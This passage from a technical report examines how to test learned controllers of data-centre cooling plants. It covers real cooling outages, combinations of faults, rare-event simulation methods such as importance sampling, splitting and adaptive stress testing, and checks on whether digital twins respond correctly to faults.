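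*Review of the Guy's and St Thomas' IT Critical Incident* (Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust, 2023) attributes the incident to a combination of poor cooling systems, ageing equipment, responsibilities split among too many people, and cooling measures on the day that were too slow and too small. Forecasters had predicted the heat the week before, and the trust concluded that someone might have foreseen a simultaneous failure. Computer Weekly adds that people had raised concerns about the cooling at one site in 2018 and nobody had fully acted on them. Both the weather and the weakness in the plant were therefore known in advance, and engineers could have written a test years earlier that combined them.

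In November 2025, a data centre near Chicago that hosts the derivatives exchange CME failed in freezing weather, stopping trading for about ten hours. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that temperatures inside passed 38 °C. It also reports that the site had backup cooling and could use free cooling from the outside air below 30 °F (about −1 °C).

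The site's owner, CyrusOne, said that staff and contractors had failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before the freeze, which overloaded the cooling system. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) also quotes CME as saying that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. The site never lost power. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), technical problems began about 12 hours before the outage.

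The outage combined a change to winter operation, a departure from procedure and an unsuccessful repair. A twin that simulates cold weather only as a supply of cold water would show a large safety margin on such a day. To reproduce the outage, it needs to let operators leave a tower in the wrong state and then make the wrong correction. According to an account of a confidential report on the causes (Carrier Management, 2025), the roughly twenty-year-old site did not automate critical functions. Industry executives quoted there see this as an argument for automatic controls that can override human mistakes.

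Automation failed in a different way in the Netherlands on 15 July 2026. Google Cloud (2026) describes a 3-millisecond voltage drop in the electricity supply to a data centre run by another company. The chiller controller went offline and did not signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. Construction work had made the redundant cooling source unavailable. The hall reached 44 °C about two hours after the fault, and cooling returned only after staff switched the pumps to manual operation.

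In this case a brief electrical disturbance, a control fault and planned maintenance coincided. Google Cloud does not mention hot weather as a cause. A twin whose shortest step is a minute can't simulate a 3-millisecond dip directly, but it can represent the dip as an event that takes the controller offline and stops the pumps, provided that someone has already worked out what such a dip does to each device.

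### Shared causes

The Dutch case shows why a fault list should include causes that trigger several faults at once. Suppose a pump and a chiller controller are each out of service for four hours a year, at independent times. On average, they would be out together for less than seven seconds a year. If a voltage dip also stops both for an hour once every two years, that average rises to half an hour, more than 250 times as long, while each device's total downtime rises only from four hours a year to about four and a half.

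The twin can model a shared cause as a single event with its own onset rate and a table of the faults it may trigger. A voltage dip might stop the pumps every time, take the controller offline half the time and drop some of the sensor readings. A heatwave might reduce chiller capacity, restrict the water supply and raise the load on the electricity grid. Planned maintenance belongs in the table as well, because it removes spare equipment for days or weeks. The dates are usually known, so the twin can treat that equipment as unavailable during the work.

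Faults with a shared cause can occur at different times. An incorrect software update could reach every controller at once but have no effect until the first hot day, so the event needs a delay for each fault as well as a probability.

### Choosing combinations to run

Shared causes identify some of the important combinations, but faults can also meet by chance, and there are too many combinations to try them all. A list of n faults contains

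$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

combinations of k faults. For 30 faults this gives the 435 pairs and 4,060 triples mentioned earlier, and also 27,405 sets of four. Each fault also has several possible sizes and start times, and each combination may behave differently in different weather.

Covering arrays reduce the number of runs by testing several combinations in each one. A pairwise covering array is a set of runs in which every pair of factors takes every combination of its settings at least once. The three conditions in the worked example have eight on-off combinations, but four runs cover all the pairs:

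| Run | Heatwave | Fouling | Low-reading sensor | Result in the example plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Passes |
| 2 | Off | On | On | Passes |
| 3 | On | Off | On | Passes |
| 4 | On | On | Off | Violation, alarm sounds |

These four runs find the violation with half the work of running all eight combinations. None of them has all three conditions on at once, though, so they miss the case in which the alarm stays silent. An array that covers every triple would include that case, but with only three factors it would require all eight combinations.

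The savings are larger with more factors. For 30 faults that are either on or off, eight runs are enough to cover every pair of settings. But a typical run then has about 15 faults on at once, so the plant will almost certainly fail, and the failure won't show which pair matters. One fault can also mask another, for instance if a dead sensor triggers the fallback controller before the learned controller has to deal with any other fault. Some combinations are impossible, such as one sensor being stuck and drifting at the same time.

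A more useful design limits each run to three faults. Each run then tests three pairs, and 150 carefully chosen runs cover all 435 pairs. If a run fails, the engineers repeat it with one fault removed at a time until they find the combination responsible. Ordinary covering arrays work better for other settings, such as the weather, the load, the operating mode and the size of each fault, because every run needs a value for each of these anyway.

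Pairwise coverage is a reasonable minimum for combinations that nobody has reason to suspect. Known dangers, such as the triple in the worked example, need their own runs. Covering a combination once doesn't show how often it causes a violation. Estimating that frequency requires sampling the conditions at known probabilities and concentrating the runs where violations are likely.

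## Finding rare failures in simulation and estimating their probability

Finding a violation and estimating its probability are different tasks, and a method that does one well can be useless for the other. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish the search for any violation, which they call falsification, from finding the most likely violation and from estimating the probability of a violation.

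A search for failures can distort the simulated conditions freely, because one credible failing episode is enough to expose a weakness. Estimating the probability of failure requires accounting for how likely each simulated episode is in the real plant. Even if 95% of the episodes in a search fail, the plant itself may fail only once in a century.

### What a clean run of random episodes proves

The simplest estimate comes from plain random simulation. The engineers draw the conditions of each episode at their assumed real frequencies, run the controller and count the violations. If a violation has probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

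$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After n episodes without a violation, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Three thousand such episodes give a bound of 0.1%, and a million give a bound of 3×10⁻⁶. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one violation and 6.3/n after two. If the engineers retrain the controller after a violation, they must restart the count because the earlier episodes tested a different controller.

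The episodes must also be independent draws. A thousand episodes that replay the same recorded heatwave test only one heatwave.

Estimating p takes many more episodes than bounding it. The number of violations in n episodes averages np and typically varies by √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Reducing this to 10% takes about 100 violations, or 100/p episodes. *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis* (Chennetier, Chraibi et al., 2022) gives the same figure for nuclear and hydroelectric systems, where failure probabilities are 10⁻⁵ or smaller. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) says that billions of simulated encounters are needed for an aircraft near-collision with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

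The hardest case in the example plant is the silent failure, in which a heatwave, a fouled exchanger and a low-reading supply sensor overheat the servers without triggering the alarm. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each one-hour episode as a single draw of these three conditions, and assume that the silent failure occurs whenever all three are present. Let a heatwave be present in 0.1% of episodes and the exchanger be fouled in 30% of those. The sensor reads low in 1% of episodes, whatever the other two conditions. Then

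$$P = 0.001 \times 0.3 \times 0.01 = 3\times10^{-6},$$

or one such hour in 38 years on average. Plain simulation would need about 33 million episodes to estimate this to within 10%. At one second per episode, that would take more than a year of computing.

### Importance sampling on the silent failure

Importance sampling makes the rare conditions common in the simulation by drawing them from a sampling distribution q(c), then corrects for this with the weights p(c)/q(c) described earlier. The estimate is the weighted average over n episodes,

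$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(c_i)\,\frac{p(c_i)}{q(c_i)},$$

where I is 1 if the episode ends in a silent failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the engineers switch each of the three conditions on with probability 0.5, independently. All three are then present in one episode out of eight. Each of these hits has the weight

$$\frac{0.001\times0.3\times0.01}{0.5\times0.5\times0.5} = 2.4\times10^{-5}.$$

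If 700 episodes produce 88 hits, the estimated failure probability is 88 × 2.4×10⁻⁵ / 700, or 3.0×10⁻⁶. The relative error is √(7/n), so a 10% error takes 700 episodes, compared with 33 million in plain simulation.

The ideal sampling distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Chennetier and colleagues point out that an estimate from it would have no random error, but that constructing it requires already knowing the failure probability. In this small example, the engineers can calculate it by multiplying the three probabilities. Importance sampling becomes useful when the outcome also depends on the size of the sensor error, the hottest hour and the timing of the load, so that nobody can predict which episodes will fail.

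### How a bad sampling distribution hides a failure

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, provided the sampling distribution can produce every failure. But the estimate from a single test can be badly wrong. Suppose the engineers think fouling is unimportant and switch it on in only 0.1% of episodes, while keeping the other two conditions at 0.5. Only one episode in 4,000 is a hit. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 78% chance of containing no hits, which gives an estimate of zero. If it contains exactly one, the estimate is 1.2×10⁻⁵, four times too high.

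If the sampling distribution covers one route to failure well but neglects another, the estimate can be too low, and this error is harder to notice than an estimate of zero. In the example plant, a supply sensor stuck at 26 °C also overheats the servers silently, even without a heatwave or fouling. Suppose this has a probability of 9×10⁻⁶ per episode, which makes the true total 12×10⁻⁶. If the engineers raise the probability of each of the original three conditions to 0.5 but leave the stuck sensor at its natural rate, 700 episodes have a 99.4% chance of missing it. They will then report 3×10⁻⁶ with an apparent error of 10%, although the true probability is four times as high.

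The stuck sensor is unlikely to appear, but if it does, it can make the estimate too high. An episode with mild weather, a clean exchanger and no low bias is much rarer in the simulation than in reality, so its weight is about 7.5. If the stuck sensor appeared in one such episode, the estimate would rise to about 1%.

Weights also become unstable when an episode contains many random draws, because the episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its draws. If engineers increase the standard deviation of the sensor noise by 10% at each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day, the average squared weight is about 82, and 1,000 episodes carry roughly as much information as 12 unweighted ones. Making a few decisive conditions more likely, such as the onset of a fault, is therefore better than disturbing everything slightly.

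### Certificates for weighted results

If a missed failure can make both an estimate and its apparent error misleading, the two are not enough for an approval. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound that holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of episodes. They start with a set of initial conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe, then test it in a more detailed simulation.

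Their method first explores the set to find where failures cluster. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of an untested condition from nearby tested ones and indicates how uncertain the prediction is. It then draws a share α of the episodes from the suspected failure region and the rest from the ordinary distribution. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. It ensures that no condition becomes much rarer in the test than in reality, and it limits every weight to at most

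$$W_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is then no greater than

$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max},$$

where Z̄ is the weighted average over N episodes and V̂ is the sample variance of the weighted results. Good sampling reduces the variance and with it the middle term.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a car braking behind another and on a simulated four-rotor drone. They estimated the drone's failure probability at about 0.0137 from a reference run of 100 million episodes. With a million episodes, the new bound was 0.0138, and the standard bound for plain simulation was 0.0143. The new bound was tighter even though the suspected failure region missed some of the actual failures.

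However, both systems failed in roughly 1% of cases, and the formula is much less helpful for failures as rare as the silent one. At 95% confidence, the last term is at least 8.6/N, no matter how well the engineers choose the sampling distribution. Certifying a probability below 10⁻⁵ would take more than 860,000 episodes, whereas plain simulation could do it with 300,000 episodes without a failure. For the 700 episodes of the worked case, half of them drawn from the ordinary distribution, the bound is about 2.5%.

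The certificate's 2.5% is much larger than the estimate of 3×10⁻⁶ because the two rest on different assumptions. The estimate is accurate only if the sampling distribution covers all the important routes to failure. The certificate accounts for a route that the 700 episodes missed, and only a large number of episodes can make such a route unlikely.

### The cross-entropy method

The engineers chose the value of 0.5 by hand, which is impractical with dozens of conditions. The cross-entropy method adjusts the sampling distribution automatically:

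1. Choose a family of sampling distributions q_θ with adjustable settings θ, such as the average sensor error.
2. Simulate a batch of episodes with the current settings.
3. Keep the failing episodes and calculate their weights.
4. Find the settings under which those weighted failures would have been most probable.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the settings stop changing much, then calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

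Step 4 solves

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i} I(c_i)\,\frac{p(c_i)}{q_{\text{old}}(c_i)}\,\log q_\theta(c_i).$$

If the first batch contains no failures, a common remedy is to use the worst tenth of the episodes instead, then tighten the criterion in later batches until it matches the real limit.

Suppose the example plant is already in the heatwave with a fouled exchanger, and the true supply temperature is 34 °C. The alarm stays silent if the supply sensor reads at least 1 K low. If the sensor error is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.43 K, this happens in 1% of episodes. A first batch of 1,000 episodes contains about ten silent failures, with an average sensor error of about −1.15 K. The method moves the mean of the sampling distribution to that value, and about 63% of the second batch then fails silently. Estimating the failure probability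 with a 10% relative error takes roughly 265 episodes from the new distribution, compared with about 10,000 from the original one.

The method needs a twin in which the engineers can set the probability of each condition and calculate how likely each draw was under both distributions. It returns a probability, and the final settings also indicate which conditions drive the failures. The estimate can be wrong when the chosen family of distributions is too simple. For example, if the plant also had a minimum water temperature, a sensor that read far too high could cause a violation. A single normal distribution centred on −1.15 K would almost never produce that error, so the estimate would leave out its contribution.

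Chennetier and colleagues applied the method to a simplified model of the pools in which EDF stores spent nuclear fuel, a system that resembles a cooling plant. The fuel heats the water, and three cooling lines with heat exchangers carry the heat away. The system has a main power supply, an emergency generator for each line, and a second source of cold water that only one line can use. It fails if the water boils down to a critical level before repairs restore the cooling.

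Raising the failure rate of every component equally works poorly in such a system. A small increase may not break the right components, while a large one breaks too many and produces implausible episodes with tiny weights. Chennetier and colleagues therefore use fault tree analysis, which identifies the component failures that can bring down the system. A minimal cut set is a group of components whose joint failure is enough to bring it down, with no unnecessary members, and the pool has 69 such sets. Their sampling distribution increasingly favours failures that bring a cut set closer to completion, and they use the cross-entropy method to adjust how strongly it does so. They report a large reduction in variance, even for the more complex of two pool configurations.

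The same analysis would help with the example plant. For silent failures, one minimal set contains the heatwave, the fouling and the low-reading sensor, and another contains only the stuck sensor. An engineer who had listed both sets would have boosted both. The pool study does not involve a learned controller, though, and a fault tree can't list a route to failure that arises from how a neural network responds to an unfamiliar reading.

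### Splitting and subset simulation

Splitting breaks one rare event into a series of less rare steps. The engineers choose a measure of progress towards failure and set several levels between normal operation and the safety limit. They simulate ordinary episodes, save the ones that reach the first level, and start new episodes from those saved states. They repeat this at each level. The probability of failure is the product

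$$P = p_1\,p_2\cdots p_k,$$

where p_j is the share of episodes that reach level j after starting from the level below.

If a tenth of the episodes pass each of six levels, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 episodes per level, the total is 6,000 episodes and the relative error is about 23%, if the results at different levels are nearly independent. Plain simulation would need more than 18 million episodes for the same accuracy. In practice, many later episodes descend from the same few early ones, so the real error is larger.

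One form of the method, which engineers call subset simulation, changes the conditions of an episode instead of restarting it from partway through. It makes small random changes to the conditions of the worst episodes, and accepts or rejects each change so that the conditions keep their correct relative probabilities. This suits cases where a set of numbers fixed at the start determines the result.

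A closely related method, forward-flux sampling, suits plants where random disturbances continue throughout the episode. Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde (2009), in *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations*, review its use for calculating how often rare transitions occur in physical systems. Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, apply it to two simulated chemical reactors with conventional controllers of the proportional-integral kind. They use a process variable such as reactor temperature as the measure of progress and proceed as follows:

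1. Simulate normal operation for a long time and save the complete state whenever the reactor crosses the first level.
2. Divide the number of crossings by the time spent in normal operation to get the crossing rate.
3. From a saved state, start several runs with fresh random noise and save those that reach the next level.
4. Repeat from every newly saved state until some runs enter the unsafe region.
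5. Multiply the crossing rate by the share of all possible branches that became unsafe.

For instance, three levels with ten new runs from each saved state allow 1,000 branches. If eight of them become unsafe, the estimated probability of becoming unsafe after a first crossing is 0.8%. With five first crossings a day, the reactor would become unsafe about once in 25 days.

Each saved state also gets its own probability of ending in failure, called the committor probability. Sudarshan and Seider used these probabilities to train models that estimate the risk of failure from current readings, aiming to build better alarms. Their study demonstrates the method on a process plant, but the failures come from random noise in the process variables rather than component faults, and the study doesn't cover drift, fouling or a learned controller.

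Splitting requires a twin that can save and restore everything that affects the future, including the deposit in the exchanger, the errors in the sensor layer, the progress of any repair and the learned controller's memory. The episodes must also contain randomness after the restart, or every copy would follow the same course.

A poor measure of progress makes the method inefficient or misleading. In the example plant, the true supply temperature is a poor measure because in mild weather it is 31 °C whether the exchanger is clean or fouled, so the method would not favour the fouled cases when choosing which to save. Spare cooling is a better measure. To keep the supply at 33 °C, the clean exchanger needs facility water no warmer than 30.5 °C, and the fouled one needs it no warmer than 29 °C. If the loop can deliver water at 27 °C, the spare cooling is 3.5 K with the clean exchanger and 2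 K with the fouled one, so the fouling is detectable before any heatwave arrives.

Splitting also can't divide a single sudden event into steps. If a pump trip causes most of the violations and has a probability of 10⁻⁶, a trip still has to occur by chance in the first batch. Importance sampling works better for that fault because it can raise the trip rate directly.

The same concern about the score applies to other guided methods. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, study failures that require both a rare set of inputs, with probability δ, and a rare course of events once those inputs are present, with probability ε. Ordinary sampling then needs about 1/(δε) episodes to find one failure, even with a perfect model of the second stage. Their remedy is to sample complete scenarios z from a tilted distribution

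$$p_\beta(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\beta S(z)},$$

where S is a score for how close the scenario comes to failure and β sets how strongly the score matters. They prove that tilting makes failures more frequent when failing scenarios tend to have higher scores than safe ones.

For silent failures, a score based on the displayed temperature would violate this condition. The low-reading sensor lowers the displayed temperature, so tilting towards high readings would steer the search away from the more dangerous case. The score has to use the true temperature and reward episodes in which the alarm stays silent.

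### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a second learned program to attack the first. The attacker chooses disturbances, such as errors in a sensor reading, and reinforcement learning improves its choices over many episodes. A typical reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t) & \text{at each step, for disturbance } x_t,\\ 0 & \text{at the end, if the system failed},\\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{at the end, if it did not},\end{cases}$$

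where d_min is the closest the episode came to failure, and α and c are positive constants. (This α has no connection with the one in the defensive mixture.) Because the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, the attacker earns most by finding the most likely disturbances that still cause a failure.

The result is one failing episode, or a family of similar ones, not a failure probability. In the example plant, a route with probability 9×10⁻⁶ would score ln(9×10⁻⁶) = −11.6, and one with probability 3×10⁻⁶ would score −12.7. The attacker would choose the first route, the stuck sensor, and might never report the second. The penalty for an episode without a failure must also be large enough. If it were only 10 points, leaving the plant alone would score better than either route.

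According to Sitorus and colleagues, adaptive stress testing only requires the simulator, here the digital twin, to report the probability of each disturbance, the distance from failure, whether the system has failed and whether the episode has ended. The method doesn't need access to the internals of the controller or the plant model, so engineers can use it to test a vendor's software without the code.

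However, it depends heavily on a realistic model of the disturbances. Suppose the twin treats sensor errors as independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 K at each five-minute step. A sensor that reads 1.5 K low for a whole day would then lower the score by 1,296 compared with an error-free day, so the attacker would avoid this fault as far too improbable. If the twin instead includes a bias that begins once in ten years and persists, starting the bias at a chosen step lowers the score by only about 14. The second model describes real sensors better and lets the search find a dangerous fault.

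### The commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of search methods with plain simulation. The team tested a commercial driving planner for automated trucks from Torc Robotics. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

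They compared random noise with adaptive stress testing and with diffusion-based failure sampling. Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model on noise sequences, keeps the 30% of its samples that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats.

| Method | Training episodes | Test episodes | Test episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | None | 2,000 | 0% |
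| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

Both search methods found collisions within 300 test episodes, after 1,000 training episodes each. Adaptive stress testing also needed preliminary trials of its settings, which took 300 episodes per setting. Even so, the result is good evidence that random testing can miss failures that a search finds in a comparable number of episodes. The rows of the table are consistent because, by the rule above, 2,000 episodes without a failure only put an upper limit of about 0.15% on the failure probability.

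Both methods chose the noise to cause collisions, so neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is the truck's failure rate. Adaptive stress testing kept finding variations of one pattern (mode collapse). The nine collisions found in the test of diffusion-based failure sampling were more varied, and the noise that caused them was far more likely. In four of them, avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than the truck physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

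Warner and colleagues assumed the sensor noise rather than measuring it on a real sensor. They used normally distributed errors that grow with distance, intended as an upper limit on the errors of a sensor that meets the specification. This is a reasonable way to test against a specification, but it doesn't cover a sensor that has stopped meeting its specification, which is the usual situation after a fault.

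### The ship and its changed controller

Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship's collision-avoidance system in a simulation assembled from separate modules, some of which can be black boxes. Their attacker steers two other ships by choosing new waypoints for them. It observes only part of the simulation's state, so it uses a neural network with memory to draw on earlier observations.

The trained attacker caused 68 collisions in 100 traffic situations. Its collision rate averaged 66.8% over five training runs, only slightly above the 65.2% average for a version without memory. Most training runs took about five days or longer on 64 processor cores. The collision rates measure how well the attacker works, not how often ships collide, particularly because its reward favours smooth courses and interception and does not model how real ships behave.

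The most useful finding for learned controllers is that an attacker trained against one controller can miss many failures in a modified version. When the team changed the collision-avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, the old attacker caused only 19 collisions, which might have looked like a large safety improvement. After more training against both versions, it caused 55, so most of the apparent improvement had come from using an attacker trained on a different controller.

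A cooling plant operator would face the same problem after every retraining. If last month's search finds few violations in this month's controller, the controller may have improved, or the search may be missing its failures. For a controller retrained daily, like that of Luo and colleagues, a five-day search would be out of date before it finished. The operator would have to retrain less often or develop a much faster search.

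### Practice in aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has used these methods together for years, each for a different part of the work. Airliners carry systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them to climb or descend. The newest, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a large table of numbers that a computer optimised in advance, so engineers can't check it by reading a list of rules.

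Katz and colleagues describe how developers tested such systems. The developers first used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to model how aircraft behave near each other. These models generate realistic encounters at realistic frequencies. The developers then estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision using plain simulation, importance sampling and the cross-entropy method, and used adaptive stress testing to look for likely failures that the designers should fix. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods guarantees finding every failure. Developers have also used formal methods, which can prove that a property holds in all cases covered by their assumptions.

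The evidence came from real flights as well as simulation. While developing the version for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters to correct the simulator and the design, then evaluated the system on flights across the United States for nine months. Once in service, such systems automatically report each instruction to climb or descend, and regulators and researchers analyse the reports for problems.

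Cooling plants have no equivalent of the radar data, as the gaps in the Berkeley fault records show. But operators could use aviation's main safety metric, the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision when the collision-avoidance system is in use divided by the probability when it isn't. For a plant, this would be the probability of a violation under the learned controller divided by the probability under the old rules, with both tested in the same simulated conditions.

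The ratio is less sensitive to uncertain fault rates than either probability alone. If both controllers fail only when the supply sensor reads low, doubling the assumed rate of that fault doubles both probabilities and leaves the ratio unchanged. The advantage disappears when the controllers have different weaknesses. In the earlier example, an error in the return sensor affects only the learned controller, so the ratio still depends on how often that sensor fails.

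Of the studies described here, only those of the spent-fuel pool and the chemical reactors deal with process plants. These studies don't include a learned controller or combine sensor faults, fouling and weather. Operators of cooling plants can adopt the algorithms, but they can't assume that the savings reported for trucks, ships and aircraft will apply to their plants.

### What the numbers inherit from the twin

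These methods search only the faults and ranges that the twin contains. If the fault model for the supply sensor stops at an error of 1.5 K, no search will find that an error of 2.1 K overheats the servers even in ordinary weather. An efficient search can cover the permitted range so thoroughly that finding no failures looks conclusive, even though faults outside that range were never tested.

The estimated probabilities also depend directly on the assumed fault rates. In the worked case, a simulation error of 10% is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. In earlier examples, the exchanger's chance of being fouled in a heatwave ranged from 15% to 50%, and the share of time with a drifting sensor ranged from 0.4% to 5%, depending on how often technicians check the sensor.

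| Assumptions | Fouled, given a heatwave | Sensor reads low | Probability of silent failure | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 15% | 0.4% | 6×10⁻⁷ | One hour in 190 years |
| Worked case | 30% | 1% | 3×10⁻⁶ | One hour in 38 years |
| Unfavourable | 50% | 5% | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | One hour in 4.6 years |

The engineers can produce such a table without new simulations by recalculating the weights with different fault rates. To do this, they need to have stored the conditions and outcome of each episode, and the original sampling distribution must have covered the relevant conditions well. The highest estimate here is about 40 times the lowest. Better calibration and cleaning records would narrow that range, but more episodes would not.

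## Checking whether the twin behaves correctly under faults

Fault rates and search methods are only useful if the twin responds to a fault as the plant would. Engineers usually fit a twin to records of healthy operation, so it can match those records closely and still respond wrongly to a fault.

Suppose the example plant sets its facility water temperature with a mixing valve, which blends cold water at 26 °C with warm water leaving the exchanger. At night the servers produce 400 kW of heat, and the clean exchanger needs facility water at 30 °C. The valve provides it by mixing equal amounts of the cold water and the warm water, which leaves the exchanger at 34 °C. Then the valve sticks in that position, and by the afternoon the load has risen to 1,000 kW.

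One engineer models this fault by holding the facility water at 30 °C. The server supply then reaches 32.5 °C, and the plant passes. Another engineer holds the valve position constant instead. As the load rises, the return water gets hotter. Half of the water entering the exchanger is return water, so the facility water settles at 36 °C and the server supply at 38.5 °C. The second engineer is right, but both twins fit records of healthy operation equally well, because in those records the valve always delivers the temperature that the controller requests.

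### What each kind of twin can extrapolate

Twins differ in how much of their behaviour comes from physical laws and how much from data. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews three forms of twin and the main uncertainty in each. In the table, x is the plant's state, u is the action and k counts time steps.

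| Kind of twin | Next state | Main uncertainty | Beyond the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | f(x_k, u_k; θ) | The parameters θ, such as UA | Reliable where the equations include the relevant physics |
| Hybrid | f(x_k, u_k; θ) + δ(x_k, u_k) | Missing physics, which the learned correction δ makes up for | The physics carries over, but the correction may not |
| Data-driven | f_φ(x_k, u_k) | The learned function itself | No physical law limits the error |

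A physics-based twin conserves energy even in conditions that nobody has recorded, but simplifications that make no difference in healthy operation can change its predictions under a fault. Suppose one twin calculates effectiveness from UA and the flows, and another uses a fixed effectiveness of 0.80, like the Frontier model's fixed values. The two agree at full flow. If the facility pump weakens to 80% of its normal flow, with the facility water at 28.5 °C, the first twin predicts a server supply temperature of 32.5 °C. The second predicts 34.1 °C and reports a violation.

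Because the old controller held the supply at 31 °C, a data-driven twin that uses a neural network could fit the records almost perfectly by predicting 31 °C regardless of the facility water. It would then predict 31 °C even with the valve stuck. Developers can estimate the uncertainty from how much several networks disagree, as Luo and colleagues did, but Chen and colleagues warn that the size of these estimates depends on modelling choices and that the resulting intervals may contain the true value less often than stated.

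A hybrid twin avoids the worst of this because its energy balance still holds. Its weakness is the learned correction, which engineers usually fit to healthy data. A correction that has learned to subtract 0.5 K at high load to compensate for a badly placed thermometer will keep doing so when the exchanger is fouled and the thermometer has been replaced.

When a prediction disagrees with the plant, engineers may not be able to tell from operating data alone whether to change a parameter, add missing physics or retrain the learned part. *On Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twins for Intelligent Automation* (Cronrath, 2023) studied such mismatches in manufacturing. Naively applied machine learning was of limited use against a fixed mismatch, and standard optimisation methods did better. Machine learning had some merit for adapting parameters inside a twin. This favours keeping the physical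 equations, at least where engineers know them, and learning a few quantities such as UA.

### Faults introduced on real equipment

The best evidence for a fault model comes from causing the fault on the real plant and comparing the response with the twin's. Jung, Yoon and Im (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Variable Air Volume Box Damper Stuck Faults*, did this in a ten-zone test building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where each room has a damper that regulates how much cold air enters. They used the building's control system to hold one damper in a fixed position, which is cheaper and safer than breaking it.

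They tested normal operation on 3 August 2023, then held the damper 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% open on the next four days. Portable heaters and a humidifier stood in for people and office equipment. The team then built a physics-based model of the building, gave it the measured weather, and compared its output with the data. Their measure of typical error was

$$\text{cv(RMSE)} = \frac{100}{\bar y}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2},$$

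where y_i is a measured value, ŷ_i the simulated one and ȳ the average measurement. They also reported the average error, which shows whether the model is consistently too high or too low.

| Damper | Typical error, room temperature | Average error, room temperature | Typical error, airflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.6% | −0.1% | 5% |
| Stuck at 0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Stuck at 20% | 2.5% | −2.3% | 10.6% |
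| Stuck at 40% | 1.5% | −0.6% | 13.4% |
| Stuck at 60% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 12.1% |

Errors in both quantities at least doubled under every fault but stayed modest. With the damper 20% open, almost all of the temperature error was in one direction. The simulated room was about 0.6 K too warm, assuming the real one averaged around 25 °C.

These figures are probably optimistic as a guide to new faults, because Jung and colleagues calibrated the model on the fault data as well as the healthy data. A harder test would be to calibrate the model without the 60% case and then predict that case. The 40% case would be too easy, because the working damper was also about 40% open. Each fault had only one day of data, and they caution that this may not be enough to generalise.

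In the models' simulation of a whole summer, the damper stuck at 60% raised the energy used to reheat the room's air by about 338%, because it let in too much cold air. That figure may well be right, but the heating coil stayed off during all four fault tests, so the measurements support the simulated temperatures and airflows under a fault much better than they support the 338%.

Jung and colleagues took their acceptance criterion from an ASHRAE guideline, which allows a typical error of up to 30% and an average error of up to 10%. For a room at 25 °C, 30% is 7.5 K, but the example plant has a margin of only 2 K. Its engineers should therefore set the permitted error in kelvins, well below that margin.

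The operator of a cooling plant could run similar tests at low load, with a technician ready to end them. Holding a valve in place takes one command, and adding 1 K to a reading in the control software reproduces a sensor bias almost exactly. Overrides don't reproduce some equipment failures, though. If the linkage to a real valve snaps, the control system may show the valve moving while it stays still. Fouling is harder to introduce on purpose, but the operator can compare the same exchanger before and after each scheduled cleaning.

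### Laboratory rigs and hardware-in-the-loop tests

Some faults are too dangerous to cause in a working plant. A laboratory rig can be run until it fails, but it is smaller and its faults may be artificial. The dried malt syrup in the rig at City, University of London, blocked heat as a real deposit would, so it tested the heat-transfer equations, but it could not test how fast deposits grow.

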